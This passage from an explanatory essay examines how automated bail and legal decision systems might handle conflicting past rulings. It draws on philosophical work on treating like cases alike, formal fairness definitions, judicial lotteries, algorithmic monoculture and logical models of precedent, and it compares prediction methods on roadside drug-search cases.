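In sentencing, researchers can at least observe later crimes, but the sentence itself affects them, since a person in prison has fewer opportunities to offend and may come out more or less likely to offend again. Punishment also has aims other than preventing crime. In a custody dispute, a researcher could follow the child's health or school results, but could not observe how the same child would have done with the other parent. Someone would also have to decide whether good marks matter more than a close relationship with a father.

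Asylum rulings are even harder to check. Applicants who win stay in the country, so nobody learns whether they would have been persecuted at home. Those who lose may return, but governments seldom record what happens to them, and a persecuted person may be unable to report it. Even a complete record would not show which rulings were correct, because the legal test is whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution. The US Supreme Court said in 1987 that a one-in-ten chance of persecution can be enough. By that standard, a judge could correctly grant asylum to ten such applicants even though nine of them would have been safe at home.

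## Treating like cases alike when earlier ones were not

Even when no later event can show which rulings were correct, a person can still complain by comparing their ruling with someone else's. The third 24-year-old has the same file as one defendant whom a judge released and another whom a judge detained. If the system detains the third defendant, that person can complain that someone with the same file was released. If it releases the third defendant, the one already in jail can complain that two people with the same file were released.

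Both complaints rest on the maxim that courts should treat like cases alike, which Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, traces to Aristotle. Applied to a divided record, the maxim leads to an awkward conclusion:

1. A court should treat like cases alike.
2. In the past, judges released some defendants like this one and detained others.
3. Any ruling on this defendant will therefore match some earlier rulings and conflict with the rest.
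4. So matching the earlier rulings cannot by itself show which ruling is fair now.

Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, deny that the earlier cases were alike, or find guidance in the record beyond individual matching cases.

### What makes two cases alike

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the maxim "treat like cases alike" has no content of its own. Applying it requires some other value that determines which people are alike, and once we have that value, the maxim is unnecessary. If the law said that anyone with at most one missed court date should be released, a new defendant who met that condition should be released because of that rule, with no need to mention earlier defendants. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman illustrate the point with a tall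 man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets. They are alike for the purposes of a widget factory but not a men's basketball team.

A trained system compares cases only by the columns in its table. The two Houston men accused of family assault had similar rows, although one had been far more violent. Schauer argues that a system of precedent also treats unlike cases as alike, but does so deliberately, to serve other goals. A trained system does so only because nobody recorded the difference. Unrecorded differences will therefore explain some of the conflict in a court's record, but much of it will remain, because judges in the sentencing experiments disagreed even when they had exactly the same file.

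Courts can accept Westen's objection and still use the maxim to detect possible errors. A court that releases one defendant and detains another should be able to name a relevant difference between them. If it can't, at least one of the rulings may be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### When the earlier ruling was wrong

Suppose two accomplices are equally guilty and the right sentence for each is 24 months, but a judge has already given the first one 12. Whether the second should also get 12 depends on a distinction that the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew in 1974, and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on justice treats as one of the major contrasts in the subject. *Non-comparative* justice means giving each person what they are due, regardless of how others are treated. *Comparative* justice concerns how one person's treatment relates to another's. Giving the second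 accomplice 24 months would be just in the non-comparative sense but unjust in the comparative one, and giving them 12 would be the reverse.

The case for consistency is weaker if the first judge was too harsh. If the first accomplice got 36 months, giving the second 36 would treat them equally by wronging the second too. Treating like cases alike is therefore at most one consideration among others, and a weak one when everyone knows the earlier ruling was too severe.

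The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry points out that complaints about automated systems can be comparative or noncomparative. A defendant who says "Someone like me went home" is making a comparative complaint, while one who says "I should have gone home" is not. If a system jails every defendant with a particular file, none of them can make the first complaint about others it judged, but they can still make the second.

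Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, argues that the maxim matters only where the reasons for a ruling leave the answer open. If good reasons settle two similar cases, they will produce the same ruling in both without the maxim. But suppose any sentence between 8 and 12 years is appropriate for a certain armed robbery, and an earlier court gave 10. A later court that gives 12 for an identical robbery has not imposed an excessive sentence, yet the robber can still ask why someone else got two years less. Marmor sees the same problem when a court must choose between values that nobody can rank, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, or apply a vague word such as "dishonest" to a borderline case.

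Marmor considers two reasons for uniformity in such cases and finds neither very strong. One is that equal sentences reassure people that the judge is not prejudiced. But a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases, so published reasons and appeals are likely to be better safeguards. The other is predictability, which matters in tax law because people plan around their taxes, but there is no reason to help robbers calculate their sentences in advance. Differing rulings let courts learn which policy works better and serve populations with different preferences. Marmor concludes that there is no general answer to whether such cases should be decided uniformly.

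When a fixed program decides cases, no judge can invent a distinction in order to punish a defendant he or she dislikes. Uniformity therefore protects people against prejudice in the individual case, though not against prejudice in the training data. But one program also replaces all the judges whose differing rulings would have served as experiments. Marmor's example assumes that both sentences are acceptable, which is easier to believe when the choice is between 10 and 12 years than when it is between going home and going to jail.

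### Five ways to use a divided record

A record might still offer guidance if its rulings tended in one direction. Marmor accepts that a court can sometimes appeal to coherence with past rulings, but only when a fairly large set of them supports related principles. When the record is divided, someone has to choose a standard for reading it.

Suppose 100 earlier defendants had the same file as the 24-year-old. Fifty appeared in a northern courthouse, where the judges released 35, and fifty in a southern courthouse, where the judges released 5. Next year, another hundred such defendants arrive, divided between the courthouses in the same way. This is how many would go home under different standards:

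| Standard | North (of 50) | South (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges carry on as before | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Follow the majority of all rulings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the majority in the local court | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Follow the most lenient ruling | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Follow the best-reasoned ruling | All or none | All or none | 100 or 0 |
| Give everyone the same chance | About 20 | About 20 | About 40 |

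Mautner, in *Luck in the Courts*, defends a version of the majority standard. Litigants depend on luck because different judges would reach different outcomes and nobody can choose their judge. Mautner argues that the main way to reduce this luck is to make each decision resemble the one that most of the system's judges would reach if they decided the case together. In the example, 40 people lose their freedom under this standard, 35 of them in the north. A system with a 50% cut-off already comes close to applying this standard, except that it gives busy judges more weight. But a tally of separate rulings does not show what the judges would decide after discussing the case.

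Following the local court frees 15 more people in the north and jails 5 more in the south, so whether a defendant is jailed depends on the courthouse. This difference may be acceptable where the law leaves a question to local choice. Marmor notes that in most federal systems, courts in one region need not follow those in another, which allows regional experiments. The difference is much harder to justify between two courthouses in the same city that apply the same statute.

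The most lenient standard benefits every defendant, but the harm falls on other people. If a fifth of those released miss their court date, the number of missed dates rises from 8 to 20. One careless or corrupt ruling would also bind every later court, and a large record almost certainly contains one. Even if judges release only 1% of a certain kind of defendant, the chance of at least one release in 300 cases is 95%. In many disputes, no ruling is lenient to everyone involved. For example, a custody decision that favours the mother disappoints the father.

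Suppose that one judge explained why a single missed court date is poor evidence of flight risk, while the others gave weaker reasons for detention or none. Following the best-reasoned ruling would address the defendant's non-comparative complaint, which none of the other standards attempts to do. But someone has to assess the reasons, and after that the number of judges on each side no longer matters, as Westen would expect. A developer can't use this standard if the data contain only facts and outcomes, without the judges' reasons.

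If everyone gets the same 40% chance of release, the total number released stays the same, but about 15 releases shift from the north courthouse to the south. The courthouse no longer affects a person's chances, but about 60 people go to jail although nothing distinguishes them from the 40 who go home.

The maxim doesn't settle the choice between these standards, because most of them would treat next year's defendants alike, at least within one courthouse, and the lottery would give them equal chances. The standards differ in who they would leave worse off.

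### A mathematical version of the maxim

Computer scientists have turned the maxim into a condition that a system can pass or fail. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call a system fair to individuals if, for every two people *x* and *y*,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d*(*x*, *y*) measures, from 0 to 1, how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible outcomes for *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. One of the paper's measures adds up the differences between the probabilities and halves the total. When the only outcomes are release and detention, this is the difference between two people's chances of release. If *d*(*x*, *y*) is 0.1 for two defendants, their chances of release may therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points.

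In this version, Westen's objection becomes a question about *d*, the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying it is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. As a possible starting point, they mention a project that helps cardiologists diagnose a patient by drawing on the consensus of physicians who have seen similar patients. Judges who disagree may have no such consensus.

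Suppose someone has settled *d*, and two defendants with identical files are 0 apart. If the northern courthouse assigns judges at random, both have a 70% chance of release before the draw. The condition applies to these chances rather than to the results, so the court satisfies it even if one defendant is then released and the other jailed. If the two defendants were in different courthouses, their chances would be 70% and 10%, which would violate the condition unless the courthouse is a relevant difference under *d*.

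Dwork and colleagues point out that any system that gives everyone the same probabilities satisfies the condition, whatever *d* is. A rule that jails everyone would therefore qualify. To avoid such useless solutions, they say the developer should choose, among all the systems that satisfy the condition, the one with the smallest average loss, where the loss measures how bad it would be to assign each outcome to each person.

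If the loss is disagreement with past rulings, this second goal may not help. Suppose two equally common types of defendant are 0.3 apart, and judges released 80% of one type and 20% of the other. The condition allows a gap of at most 30 points between their chances of release, and the system matches the most rulings when it uses the whole gap. It can release 100% of the first type and 70% of the second, or 30% and 0%. Either way, it conflicts with 41% of past rulings on average. So systems that jail 15% and 85% of these defendants are equally fair by this definition and equally accurate. The condition covers only comparative justice, and the loss doesn't measure what anyone deserves.

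### Equal rates between groups

Another common test is *statistical parity*, which requires a system to release the same share of each group. A system can pass this test even if it treats every individual arbitrarily. If Fischman's two evenly split judges always disagreed, each could still release half of both groups, even though every defendant's freedom would depend on which judge was assigned.

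Arbitrary treatment may also affect only one group. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants each contain 60 low-risk people and 40 high-risk people, and a court releases 60 from each group. In group A, it studies the files and releases the 60 low-risk people. In group B, it chooses 60 people at random, and so releases about 36 low-risk and 24 high-risk people. The release rates are equal, but about 24 low-risk people in group B are in jail only because of chance.

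Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version of this, in which an organisation deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their failures will seem to justify later discrimination. In the court example, nobody needs to intend harm. The 24 high-risk people from group B will miss more court dates than low-risk people released in their place would have, so the group will look riskier in the next set of training data.

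Fairness to individuals doesn't guarantee equal rates either. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a clean record, and people with and without one are 0.5 apart. Making group B's records match group A's would mean moving 20% of its members a distance of 0.5, an average of 0.1 over the whole group. Dwork and colleagues prove that this average, called the Earthmover distance, is the largest gap in group rates that their condition allows, so the gap here could be 10 percentage points. If group B's records are longer only because the police stop its members more often, the condition lets that unfairness into the decisions. Dwork and colleagues therefore also describe a system that enforces equal rates and keeps the individual condition within each group but relaxes it between groups.

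### Deciding by lot

A sharp cut-off breaks the condition for people close to the line. Suppose two defendants are 0.02 apart, with predicted release probabilities of 51% and 49%. A 50% cut-off releases one and detains the other, so their chances differ by 100 points. Moving the cut-off only changes which defendants this affects. If a chain of small differences connects a defendant whom the system releases with one whom it detains, the decision has to change somewhere along the chain. Unless the system treats everyone in the chain identically, it can satisfy the condition there only by drawing lots, with chances that change gradually from one defendant to the next.

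American judges who openly decide cases by chance risk their careers. Samaha describes the case of Helen Brown, a family court judge in Michigan, who had to decide whether two children should spend Christmas Eve with their father or their grandparents. Brown found the arguments equally strong and tossed a coin, and the father won. The state's high court censured Brown, who also faced another misconduct charge. In New York, a judge who tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail was barred from office. Yet most courts assign cases to judges at random, and Samaha points out that this effectively decides some of those cases at random too.

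The philosopher John Broome, whom Samaha cites, offers the classic argument for lotteries. When several people have equally strong claims to something scarce and indivisible, an equal chance gives each of them a "surrogate satisfaction". Lotteries are also cheap to run, and nobody can influence an honest one through friendship or bribery, although other simple rules, such as favouring the oldest person, have the same advantages. Lotteries also produce information, as the random assignment of judges does.

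Broome's argument fits bail poorly because release is not usually scarce. A court can release all 100 identical defendants. The argument fits better if the jail has a limited number of beds, or if a developer has fixed in advance what share of defendants the system will release. If only 40 of the 100 can go home, drawing lots seems fairer than choosing by postcode.

The objections are also stronger when liberty is at stake. A lottery ignores everything that makes one person more deserving than another, and the loser gets no reasoning to dispute. In 1972, members of the US Supreme Court condemned the death penalty as states then applied it, comparing the few who received it to people struck by lightning. Samaha adds that careless judges might use coin tosses to clear their dockets. He thinks that, in theory, judges should almost certainly decide some cases on the merits by coin toss, but that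 a complete ban may still be the best rule for imperfect judges.

Samaha nevertheless defends assigning cases to judges by lottery. Good judges are scarce and can't be divided up, so random assignment gives every litigant a fair chance of getting one. It also respects the political process that appointed this mix of judges. The legal scholar John Coons, whom Samaha cites, suggested that assigning a judge at random also differs from deciding a case at random, because the litigant still has a chance to persuade the judge. A defendant whose release depends on a computer's random number doesn't have that chance.

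Samaha warns that a lottery is only as defensible as the pool it draws from. Neither the judges nor a model's probabilities were chosen to represent all the reasonable answers to hard questions. Broome's argument would require equal chances for equal claims, but the model's probabilities measure judges' habits, not the strength of anyone's claim.

### The same mistake for everyone

If one rule is applied to everybody, a defendant's outcome no longer depends on which judge hears the case, but the rule's errors all fall on the same kinds of people. Suppose 1,000 defendants of a certain kind appear each year and all of them should be released. If a fifth of the judges wrongly detain such people, about 200 go to jail. If a single system replaces the judges, and there is a one-in-five chance that it wrongly detains all defendants of this kind, the expected number of wrongful detentions is still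 200, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

If the system wrongly detains all 1,000 defendants, none of them can complain of being treated worse than the others. The mistake may be easy to correct because it is uniform, since one successful appeal could free them all. But it may also be harder to notice, because a system that detains all such defendants produces none of the evidence that lenient judges provide when they release some.

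In discussing uniform errors in hiring and lending, Creel and Hellman argue that a single employer who uses an irrational test usually wrongs nobody, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. The moral problem begins when so many employers use the same test that a person it misjudges can't find work anywhere. Breaking up a monopoly may not prevent this, because companies that train their systems on the same data may reject the same people.

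Creel and Hellman propose a remedy that relies on several models being equally accurate but making different mistakes. Suppose ten applicants are highly qualified, and one model overlooks only Juan while another overlooks only Alice. If employers all use the same model, either Juan or Alice will never get an interview. Creel and Hellman recommend keeping several good models and choosing one at random for each decision, so that both get some interviews and the employers lose little or nothing.

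The economics of hiring provides another argument against *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than each person it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

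An example with three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to any firm, shows how this can happen. Suppose a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates that it puts in the wrong order, by a factor of 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The evaluators then put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's new employee is:

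| | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | 61.8 | 63.8 |
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 61.4 | 62.1 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 61.8 each, although both would have got 62.1 with their own evaluators. They do worse because the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, which comes from the same flawed ranking as its first. A separate ranking may put someone else at the top, and that person is on average better than the algorithm's second choice.

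In this example the loss is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the loss is also limited in a much more general model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. When every firm chooses its source in its own interest, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. This guarantee requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A source with a systematic bias may not meet that requirement, and if it falls far enough short, the loss has no limit.

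Little of this mathematics applies to courts. The loss in the hiring model occurs because the first firm takes a candidate the second firm might have wanted, but when a judge releases one defendant, the next judge can still release another. A shared algorithm in court makes errors more alike, but it doesn't reduce the average quality of rulings in the way Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

The argument about exclusion applies only partly to courts, because a defendant can't take the case to another court the way a rejected applicant can try another employer. Someone who has one hearing in a lifetime depends on a single decision, whether a judge or a system makes it. Creel and Hellman also treat criminal justice differently, because the stakes there create a duty of accuracy. An arbitrary detention therefore wrongs the defendant even if it happens only once, so their tolerance of isolated errors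 in other settings doesn't excuse a court whose judges rule inconsistently.

Using one system for many cases matters more for people who face it repeatedly. Suppose the 24-year-old is arrested three times on similar facts, and 40% of judges would release such a defendant. If a judge is chosen at random each time, the chance of detention all three times is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If one system decides all three cases and would detain such a defendant, detention all three times is certain. Choosing at random between several good models would make repeated detention less likely, but it would also bring back the complaint that two people with identical files got different answers. That trade-off seems better for job interviews, where people have many chances and each matters less, than for decisions about jail.

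An appeal is another repeated encounter, and it helps most when the second decision is independent of the first. If two randomly chosen judges each considered the 24-year-old's case afresh, the chance that at least one would favour release is 64%, compared with 40% for one judge. Real appeals increase the chance by less, since appeal courts often defer to the first decision. Samaha notes that in the United States, an appeal may eventually reach a decision-maker who was not randomly assigned, such as the head of a department or a supreme court that sits as a full bench. This reduces the role of chance, although few litigants get that far. If the same model makes the first decision and advises the appeal court, it may repeat its mistake. A court that automates the first decision therefore has good reason to let human judges hear the appeal and form a view of the case before they see the system's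 answer.

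## What conflicting precedents require of the next decision

A majority count treats every past ruling as a vote. A court that follows precedent instead asks whether an earlier ruling obliges it to decide the new case a particular way, and one ruling can be enough. Legal theorists have described this obligation mathematically, and some have recently extended the description to cover rulings that contradict each other.

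### Following a precedent, in formal terms

These theorists describe a case by its *factors*, the legally relevant facts, and assume that each factor always favours the same side. In *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, Mullins (2026) gives the example of a passenger who sued an airline for discrimination because it refused to carry their pet crocodile. The crocodile was caged or leashed, which favours the passenger, but it was a safety risk, which favours the airline. The airline won.

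The *result model* is the simplest account of what a ruling requires of later decisions. It relies on *a fortiori* reasoning: the side that won a case must also win any other case that is at least as strong for it, meaning one with every factor that favoured it and no additional factor against it. If a court has ruled that an airline may refuse a caged crocodile, the airline may also refuse a loose one. But if the next passenger brings a leashed dog that is a safety risk and also the passenger's assistance animal, the passenger has a factor that was missing from the crocodile case, so the court may rule either way.

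The *reason model* also takes account of why the court ruled as it did. The legal theorist Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) developed a formal model of this kind. In this model, a court that rules for one side for a given reason ranks that reason above every combination of opposing factors in the case, and later courts may not reverse the ranking.

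The crocodile ruling ranks the safety risk above the leash or cage. A court may therefore rule for the dog's owner because the dog is an assistance animal, but not because it is on a leash. Suppose the court rules for the owner on that ground, and the next passenger brings an assistance dog that is a safety risk and has no leash. Under the result model, the court is again free to rule either way, because a factor that favoured the earlier winner is missing. Under the reason model, this passenger must win, because the court in the first dog case ranked the need for assistance above the safety risk without relying on the leash.

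### When the record contradicts itself

Horty's original rule allows a ruling only if adding it leaves the case base free of contradictory rankings. If the case base already contains a contradiction, no new ruling can remove it. Canavotto (2022) points out in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* that the rule would then forbid every possible decision in every new case, including cases unrelated to the contradiction.

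Canavotto studies a repair that Horty had suggested: a court need not keep the case base consistent, but it must not introduce any *new* inconsistency. The main example uses abstract factors, which are easier to follow with facts from Canavotto's other examples. People who have moved abroad want to pay their income tax there, and their home country objects. Call the first two Ana and Ben:

- Ana spent only one month abroad and still owned a house at home, but she had a permanent job abroad. The home country won because of the short stay.
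- Ben also spent only one month abroad, but he had a permanent job and a bank account there. Ben won because of the job.

In Ana's case, the short stay outweighed the job, while in Ben's the reverse was true. Cleo's case has all four factors: the short stay, the house, the job and the bank account.

If the court ruled for Cleo because of the job alone, it would rank the job above the short stay and the house together. In Ana's case, the short stay outweighed the job even without a house, so the short stay and the house together must outweigh it too. Ben had no house, so his case does not cover this combination. The ruling would therefore create a new contradiction, and the court may not make it. The court may rule for Cleo because of the job and the bank account together, since Ana had no bank account. Similarly, the court may not rule for the home country because of the short stay alone,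 but it may do so because of the short stay and the house together.

The rule gives these results for Cleo and for three other taxpayers:

| Facts of the new case | May the home country win? | May the taxpayer win? |
|---|---|---|
| Short stay, job | Yes | Yes |
| Short stay, house, job | Yes | No |
| Short stay, job, bank account | No | Yes |
| Short stay, house, job, bank account | Yes, if the house is part of the reason | Yes, if the bank account is part of the reason |

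The last row shows a weakness in the rule. Cleo could win on the bank account alone, although most people would think it much less important than a permanent job. The rule allows this only because no court has yet ruled that a bank account is too weak a reason. The rule stops a court from reusing a reason that has already lost to the same opposing factors, but it doesn't require the reason to be a good one.

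### Why duties never conflict, and what stays open

Canavotto proves that contradictory precedents can't produce contradictory duties, so a court never has to rule for both sides. The proof is easiest to follow with a test that Canavotto shows is equivalent to the rule. Under this test, a court may not make a ruling if some earlier case *defeats* it and no earlier case *supports* it.

An earlier case defeats a proposed ruling if the other side won it for a reason that is also present now, and the reason for the proposed ruling was present then. An earlier case supports the proposed ruling if the same side won it for a reason that the proposed ruling also includes, and every factor that favors the other side now was also present then.

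Whenever the precedents rule out a decision for one side, they allow a decision for the other. Suppose the taxpayer cannot win a new case on any grounds. Then some earlier case defeats even a ruling that relies on every factor in the taxpayer's favour. The home country won that earlier case for a reason that is present again now, even though the taxpayer there had every favourable factor that the new taxpayer has. The earlier case therefore also supports a ruling for the home country, if the court relies on every factor in the home country's favour, so the precedents allow the home country to win.

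The test is also quick to apply. With ten factors on each side, checking the rule directly would require comparing more than a million pairs of reasons. If each side had won 100 earlier cases, the test would take at most 300 comparisons.

In any new case, a court must rule for one side, must rule for the other, or may choose. It may choose in the case of the 24-year-old whose file matches one earlier release and one earlier detention, because each ruling supports the same outcome here, provided that each judge gave a reason that applies again. The defendant's liberty therefore still depends on the judge. Both outcomes would remain open even if the record held 99 releases and one detention, and even if that detention had been careless.

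Canavotto suggests comparing the permitted rulings by counting earlier cases. One ruling is better than a competing one if fewer cases defeat it and at least as many support it. With 99 releases and one detention, this favours release, but only by bringing back the majority standard. With one of each, it produces a tie. It doesn't help Cleo either, because no earlier case defeats or supports a ruling for either side that is based on both of that side's factors. Canavotto also doesn't say what to do when each side has some possible rulings that are better than some of the other side's.

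### Reading a precedent narrowly

A later court may also deal with an awkward precedent by treating a fact as essential to the earlier ruling even though the earlier court did not rely on it, as Mullins describes. Britain's House of Lords did this with old cases that stopped employees from suing their employer for injuries caused by a fellow employee. It limited those cases to situations where both employees were engaged in the same activity.

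A court could use the same technique to remove the contradiction between Ana's case and Ben's by reading Ana's as resting on both the short stay and the house, since Ben had no house. But if courts could always do this, they could confine any precedent to its exact combination of facts. Mullins proves that the reason model would then become equivalent to the result model, and the earlier courts' stated reasons would have no force of their own. Mullins therefore treats the practice as a limited form of overruling, not as an ordinary way of distinguishing cases.

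Reading precedents narrowly can't remove every contradiction. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example about trade secrets. In the first case, the owner had taken security measures but had told outsiders the secret, and the product was easy to reverse-engineer. The owner won. In the second, the owner had taken security measures and told nobody, the product was again easy to reverse-engineer, and the defendant had obtained the secret by deception. The owner lost, even though every difference between the two cases made the second stronger for the owner. The outcomes themselves conflict, whatever reasons the courts gave. If a third case has all four factors (security measures, disclosure to outsiders, easy reverse-engineering and deception), it is at least as strong for the owner as the first case, which the owner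 won, and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, which the defendant won.

### Court rank, dates and mistakes

The facts alone can't settle the third trade-secret case. Lawyers would also ask which courts made the earlier rulings and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formalises a rule that American courts, among others, use for such conflicts: follow the most recent ruling of the highest court. The usual justification is that political, economic or social changes may alter how a court views a precedent.

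Before applying this rule, a court has to discard rulings that do not bind it. Some come from lower courts or from courts of equal rank. Others no longer bind because a court with the power to *overrule* them later did so by deciding a relevant case the other way. A ruling may also be *per incuriam*, meaning that the court made it in ignorance of a binding precedent. A court may ignore its own *per incuriam* rulings, but in this model, which follows English practice, it may not ignore those of a higher court.

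In the 2025 paper, Di Florio and colleagues work through six precedents for a new case in the English High Court. All six are relevant on their facts:

| Precedent, oldest first | Court | Winner | Does the High Court have to consider it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | Plaintiff | No, the Supreme Court overruled it in case 3 |
| 2 | A court below the Supreme Court | Plaintiff | Yes |
| 3 | Supreme Court | Defendant | Yes |
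| 4 | High Court | Plaintiff | No, it went against case 3 without the power to do so |
| 5 | County court | Defendant | No, the court is lower |
| 6 | County court | Plaintiff | No, the court is lower |

Only cases 2 and 3 remain, and case 3 prevails because it comes from the higher court. The defendant must therefore win, although plaintiffs won four of the six cases. A pooled model that gave all six rulings equal weight would lean towards the plaintiff. Di Florio and colleagues hope logical models like theirs will help check whether a trained system's output is consistent with binding precedent, but they have not yet built such a checker.

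Deciding which rulings have lost their force can require tracing a long chain of cases. If a court ignores a binding precedent when it overrules an older ruling, the overruling fails and the older ruling regains its force. But a court that appears to have ignored a binding precedent has made no mistake if another court had already overruled that precedent. A developer who deletes every overruled case from the training data could therefore delete some that are still good law.

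The 2024 paper proves that the rule gives exactly one answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two of the remaining precedents from the highest court date from the same time. "The same time" can mean the same day or even the same week, because a court can't follow a ruling whose reasons are still unpublished. If the highest court decides two such cases opposite ways in one week, a lower court may follow either.

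If no binding precedent remains, the rule cannot settle the case. This happens with the 24-year-old, because the two earlier judges sat in the same courthouse and had equal rank. It also happens with many of the disagreements a system learns from, which are usually between trial judges who need not follow one another. Rank and date can settle conflicts between the rulings of higher courts, but most of the rows in a table of bail decisions come from the lowest courts.

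Even a clear answer may be wrong. Suppose the Court of Appeal rules for a plaintiff and later, having overlooked that ruling, decides a similar case for the defendant. The later ruling is a mistake by the Court of Appeal's own standards. In this model the High Court still has to follow it, because it is the higher court's more recent ruling.

### Predicting roadside drug cases

A developer whose data lack ranks and dates has to handle conflicts another way. *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) compares several methods on 201 American cases about roadside drug searches. In each case, a court decided whether the police had enough suspicion to keep a driver at the roadside, and in about 62% of cases it found that they did. American courts at every level apply the same legal standard to this question, but their rulings still conflict.

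The data describe each case by 18 yes-or-no factors, such as whether the driver seemed nervous or refused a search. All of them favour the prosecution, which makes the result model simple. If the prosecution won a case with certain factors, it should win any case with at least those factors. If the driver won, drivers should win any case with the same factors or only some of them.

Morello and colleagues tested four ways of using the precedents that apply to a case:

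- The strict method predicts an outcome only if all the applicable precedents agree, and otherwise abstains.
- The majority method counts the precedents on each side and abstains if there is a tie.
- The weighted vote also counts precedents, but each one votes with a probability that depends on its *reliability*. This is the share of the other cases it governs in which the court ruled as the precedent requires.
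- The log-odds method combines reliabilities as pieces of evidence, so a few strong precedents can outweigh many weak ones.

In the log-odds method, let *B* be the odds that the prosecution wins an average case, let *K* be the number of precedents the method uses, and let *θ* be the reliability of each. Then

odds that the prosecution wins = *B*^(1−*K*) × (product of *θ*/(1 − *θ*) over the prosecution's precedents) × (product of (1 − *θ*)/*θ* over the driver's precedents)

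Each precedent's reliability already reflects how often the prosecution wins in general, so multiplying *K* of them together would count that advantage *K* times. The power of *B* corrects for this. Suppose both sides win equally often, so *B* is 1, and two precedents with a reliability of 60% favour the prosecution while one with a reliability of 80% favours the driver. The prosecution's odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.56, a probability of 36%, so the method predicts that the driver will win. In the weighted vote, the prosecution would win by 1.2 votes to 0.8.

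The formula treats the precedents as independent evidence, but they often aren't, so the method drops precedents that add little. If the prosecution won one case with two factors and another with the same two plus a third, and both apply, the method keeps only the case with three. A reliability estimate based on five cases is also less certain than one based on fifty, so the method averages its prediction over many plausible values of *θ*.

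Morello and colleagues also trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. They split the data 30 times, each time training on 80% of the cases and testing on the rest. These are the average results, with F1 averaged equally over the two outcomes:

| Method | Share of cases answered | F1 on the cases answered | F1 on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.7% | 84.1% | 73.3% |
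| Majority | 82.9% | 78.6% | 75.1% |
| Weighted vote | 85.9% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Log-odds | 85.9% | 78.3% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 100% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

For the last column, the researchers counted each abstention as a prediction that the prosecution would win, because the prosecution wins more often. The strict method's 84.1% excludes almost a third of the cases, including every one in which the applicable precedents conflict.

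Across all the cases, the five methods are within about two points of each other in accuracy. The log-odds method beats the random forest by less than 1.5 points and a simple majority count by 0.3. These differences are too small to establish which method is best. Each test used only about 40 cases, so one more correct prediction raises accuracy by about 2.5 points, and the 30 tests reused the same 201 cases. The results suggest that using precedents explicitly reduces accuracy little or not at all compared with a random forest. It also lets the system list the cases behind each prediction. The log-odds method cites an average of 2.5 precedents per case, and the weighted vote cites 6.1.

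The system's confidence estimates are also useful. When Morello and colleagues made it abstain on cases where its confidence was lower, F1 on the remaining cases generally rose. It abstained on many cases in which all the applicable precedents agreed, while its confidence remained high for several in which they conflicted. Agreement among a few unreliable precedents can therefore be a worse guide than a conflict between a strong precedent and a weak one.

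### One strong precedent against two weak ones

Morello and colleagues illustrate the difference between the methods with a case they call c1, in which the driver won. The court noted that the driver was nervous, refused consent to a search and gave suspicious or inconsistent answers. The data also record a factor labelled only "other". Three precedents apply:

| Precedent | Factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|
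| c2 | Nervousness, refusal, suspicious answers | Prosecution |
| c3 | Nervousness, suspicious answers | Prosecution |
| c4 | Nervousness, refusal, suspicious answers, "other" | Driver |

The majority method counts two precedents against one and wrongly predicts that the prosecution will win. The log-odds method drops c3 because c2 contains all of c3's factors. It then compares c2 with c4 and correctly predicts that the driver will win, partly because c4 is more reliable than c2 and partly because c3 no longer counts against c4.

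Reliability in this sense depends on how other courts ruled, so it may just reward the majority view, and on identical files it does only that. Suppose a record consists of 100 identical files, and the prosecution won 60 of them. A precedent for the prosecution agrees with about 60% of the other rulings, and a precedent for the driver with about 40%. If the log-odds method keeps one precedent from each side, the prosecution's odds are (1/1.5) × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. A pooled model would also give 60%.

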